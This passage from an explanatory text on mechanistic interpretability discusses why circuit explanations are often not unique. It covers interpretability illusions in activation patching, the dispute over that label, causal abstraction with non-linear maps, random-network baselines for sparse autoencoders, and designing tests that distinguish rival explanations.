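| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (invented) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Count as "on" above 0.5 | off | on | on | on |
| Count as "on" above 1.5 | off | off | off | on |

With the first cutoff the neuron is an OR gate, and with the second it is an AND gate. Its activations don't favour either.

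The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is stricter because it uses interventions, but 159 mappings passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one. These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms, since two circuits that differ by one connection count as two.

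It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, so a model that does many things may also have fewer. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. There is already some evidence that it doesn't. For example, the CircuitKIT circuit for the indirect-object task (IOI) scored well but had different top components from the hand-made one.

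Different models can also behave alike but use different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six got at least 98.9% of IOI prompts right. The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads between prompts to find the smallest set of heads that carried the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other models needed two each. A circuit found in one model is therefore only a hypothesis about another, even if the two behave almost identically.

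The same experiment is more encouraging about circuits within a single model. In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough to meet the threshold. A narrow question with a fixed threshold can therefore have a unique answer, although here the answer identifies only which heads carry the information, not how they compute it.

### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

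Patching part of an activation can also suggest an explanation that doesn't describe what the model normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 2 on prompt A and −2 on prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on both prompts, although later layers would respond if it changed. The first direction is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. A researcher now patches from A into B:

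| What the researcher patches | Activation on B afterwards | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | – |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | None |
| Only the first number | (2, 0) | None |
| Only the second number | (−2, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, 2) | The output changes |

To patch along the diagonal, the researcher takes the difference between the two activations, (4, 0), and keeps only the part along (1, 1), which is (2, 2). Adding this to (−2, 0) gives (0, 2). The difference in the first number has changed the second, which now has a value it has on neither prompt. The patch changes the answer, so the diagonal direction seems to store the relevant information, but on ordinary prompts the second number contributes nothing to the difference.

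Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the S-inhibition heads' signal about the position of the repeated name. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction inside the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

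| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

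Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that the MLP's final matrix ignores. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and the researchers consider it a faithful representation of the names' positions.

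Disconnected directions are common inside an MLP. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's final matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. A search that selects directions by how much they change the answer therefore has many disconnected directions it could combine with a dormant one.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these effects reflect how the network represents information.

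Wu and colleagues first object that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. They use a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the third number clearly carries the signal. If x is 1 and a researcher patches in the third number from a run with x = 5, the output becomes 5. Wu and colleagues then removed the part of the third number's direction that doesn't affect the output and patched along what was left. The output reached only 1.8, so even this direction would count as an illusion under the test.

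This objection depends on a detail of the calculation. Makelov and colleagues define patching for a direction of length 1, but the leftover part is shorter than that. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the result worse. In fact, rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5:

leftover direction, rescaled = (0, 2, 1) ÷ √5

patched activation = (1, 0, 1) + ⅘ × (0, 2, 1) = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

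output = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5

The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction in this network, because only one direction affects the output. The toy example therefore doesn't support either side. Makelov and colleagues themselves call its labels artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the faithful direction with the illusory one. They add that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

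The objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch switched only 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any structure. They also show that the logit difference can exaggerate a small change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest going to the wrong name, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a small switching rate is compatible with a real effect, because several components of a circuit often send the same signal. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work on other facts.

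Researchers still disagree about the word itself, but *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a useful way to measure the effect. It compares every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. To a first approximation, if researchers split an activation into parts at right angles, the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the two-number example, the diagonal patch adds 2 to the second number and the patch along the other diagonal, (1, −1), subtracts 2, so the total is 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

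How much a learned direction's effect exceeds that of the whole activation depends largely on how researchers train the direction. For a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a direction just before the output that had three times the effect of the whole activation. They had trained it with DAS, which kept rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained it to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

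This comparison separates what the network does on ordinary prompts, which is what a circuit explanation is normally about, from what an intervention can make it do. It doesn't settle whether the extra effect is an illusion or a hidden ability of the network. For transcoder features, the parts need not add up in this way, but patching the whole MLP output is still a useful reference.

### When any network matches any algorithm

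DAS belongs to a wider approach called causal abstraction. The researcher proposes a high-level algorithm, such as "find the repeated name, then output the other one", and looks for a map between its variables and the model's activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching activations in the model always lead to the same answer, the model counts as implementing the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such changes for which the answers agree.

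Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this standard is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because any network can then match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it.

Roughly, this is because a complex enough map can do the task itself, so the network only has to preserve the information about the prompt. If every prompt produces a distinct activation, the map can recover the prompt from it, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that produces that answer.

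With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the IOI algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map needed may provide evidence that accuracy alone doesn't.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate an activation but can't bend it. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to these maps. This restriction assumes that the model represents the relevant information linearly, which may be false for some concepts, such as numbers represented on a helix. Researchers who allow more complex maps to capture these concepts have no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be.

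A linear map can also be too permissive. Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects even with a single learned direction, which is about the simplest map possible. They suggest also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that location, as measured by patching the whole activation. How to build this requirement into the theory is still an open question. Wu and colleagues defend the more familiar safeguard of training the map on many examples and testing it on others. This helps against memorisation, but a direction that works on new prompts can still use a pathway that is normally dormant in the model.

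An analyst who groups features by hand is choosing how activations map to concepts, so it makes sense to fix the grouping rule before running interventions.

### Random networks as a baseline

Running a method on an untrained network is a simple way to check whether the method's results depend on learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise for every token, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it appeared.

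They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model labelled each feature, and the label's score depended on how well a language model could use it to recognise correctly highlighted tokens. In the larger models, SAEs from trained and random networks had similar scores, while those from the noise control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were often similar too.

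A network with random weights can still pass on patterns in its input. If the word "river" always has the same starting vector, its activations in later layers will probably differ from those of other words. An SAE can then learn a feature that is accurately labelled "the word river", even though the label describes the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

The label scores missed a difference between the features of trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to stay low.

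The result also has exceptions. Label scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. In models trained on chess, SAEs found much more meaningful structure than in random ones. Given these exceptions, the result shows only that a good average label score is poor evidence of learned computation, not that SAE features are generally meaningless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues this research by examining whether SAEs beat random baselines.

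The equivalent check for circuits is to repeat the whole search on a model with scrambled weights, as Conmy and colleagues did for mask learning. The scrambled model won't answer "Austin" to the Dallas question, so the most useful scores to compare are those that don't depend on a correct answer, such as label quality, the consistency of feature groups, and the success of learned maps.

### Does the graph explain the model or its substitute?

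Another objection to attribution graphs is that researchers build them from a replacement model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such a graph explains the replacement, and applies to the original model only if the replacement is faithful. They compare this to biologists studying a convenient organism and assuming that the results hold for another. Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test, so matching outputs alone do not show that the transcoder's readable parts correspond to anything in the original model.

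The argument holds for outputs, but it leaves out some of the evidence researchers collect. They train a transcoder to match each MLP layer's output, not just the final answer, and the disturbance tests by Ameisen and colleagues also compared internal responses. Those responses matched only partly, which is a more specific reason for caution than the general possibility that the mechanism differs.

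Interventions on the original model answer the objection better. In the Dallas test, the original model itself produced the new answer, "Sacramento", which it probably would not have done if the graph had shown a link that the model lacks. Šekrst and Geld accept this and call the test the best available standard, but they add that it only reduces the problem, because the features still come from the transcoder.

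An attribution graph can miss a step and still correctly predict the result of an intervention. For example, if a cross-layer transcoder has skipped the "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin", suppressing its "Dallas" feature in the original model would still make "Austin" less likely, as the graph predicts.

The second case is an intervention that supplies new information. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment on natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into an English description and back. Researchers edited a description to say that a task penalised even numbers instead of rewarding them, which changed the activation and, in turn, the model's answers. The edit may have changed the model's belief about the task, or it may have worked much like adding a sentence to the prompt. The same doubt applies to amplifying the California features in the Dallas test, but not to setting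 the Texas features to zero, because that adds no information about another state.

### Choosing between rival explanations

More tests help only if the rival explanations predict different results. An extreme example from He and colleagues is a pair of small networks with the same outputs but different internal connections. No number of tests on the inputs and outputs would change the odds between them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reached the same odds in about four.

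They also derive a lower limit on the number of trials. For two explanations and a 5% error rate, it is:

average number of trials ≥ ln(20) ÷ information per trial

The average information per prompt is the KL divergence between the two explanations' predictions. Suppose the true explanation predicts that a patch will switch the answer on 90% of prompts. If its rival predicts 50%, each prompt gives 0.37 units on average, and the researcher needs an average of at least 8 prompts. If the rival predicts 85%, that minimum rises to about 275 prompts. Looking for a test on which the explanations disagree strongly is usually better than running many more trials of one that barely separates them.

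For the Dallas question, one explanation is that the model first works out the state. Another is that it associates Dallas directly with Austin, while the Texas features are active but unimportant. The two differ on several tests:

| Test | If the model uses the state | If it uses a direct association |
|---|---|---|
| Set the Texas features to zero | "Austin" becomes less likely | Little change |
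| Replace Dallas with a small Texan town seldom mentioned with Austin | Still answers "Austin" if it knows the state | Often fails |
| Say in the prompt that a fictional town is in Texas | Answers "Austin" | Has no association to use |

The first test can mislead if other components compensate, so it isn't enough on its own. The other two use new kinds of prompt because, if an explanation came from famous cities, testing it on more famous cities won't show whether the model has learned a general rule or many separate associations. The results may also be mixed, since Gemma-2-2B seems to use both routes. In that case, it is more useful to measure how much each route contributes on a given kind of prompt.

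Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different assumptions. EAP and EAP-IG both score edges using gradients, so they can easily produce the same error. A transcoder graph, a neuron circuit and direct patching of whole components have less in common. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues' neuron groups match Anthropic's transcoder groups, which makes it less likely that the "Texas" step is just a product of transcoder training, though the two studies used different models. A better test would be to run both methods on one model and have analysts label each method's units without seeing the other result.

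More than one explanation may pass every practical test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this is acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the model and the explanations do that equally well. It is a bigger problem when someone wants to know which mechanism the model uses, for example to judge how it will behave on untested prompts, because explanations that agree on all the tested prompts can make opposite predictions about new ones.
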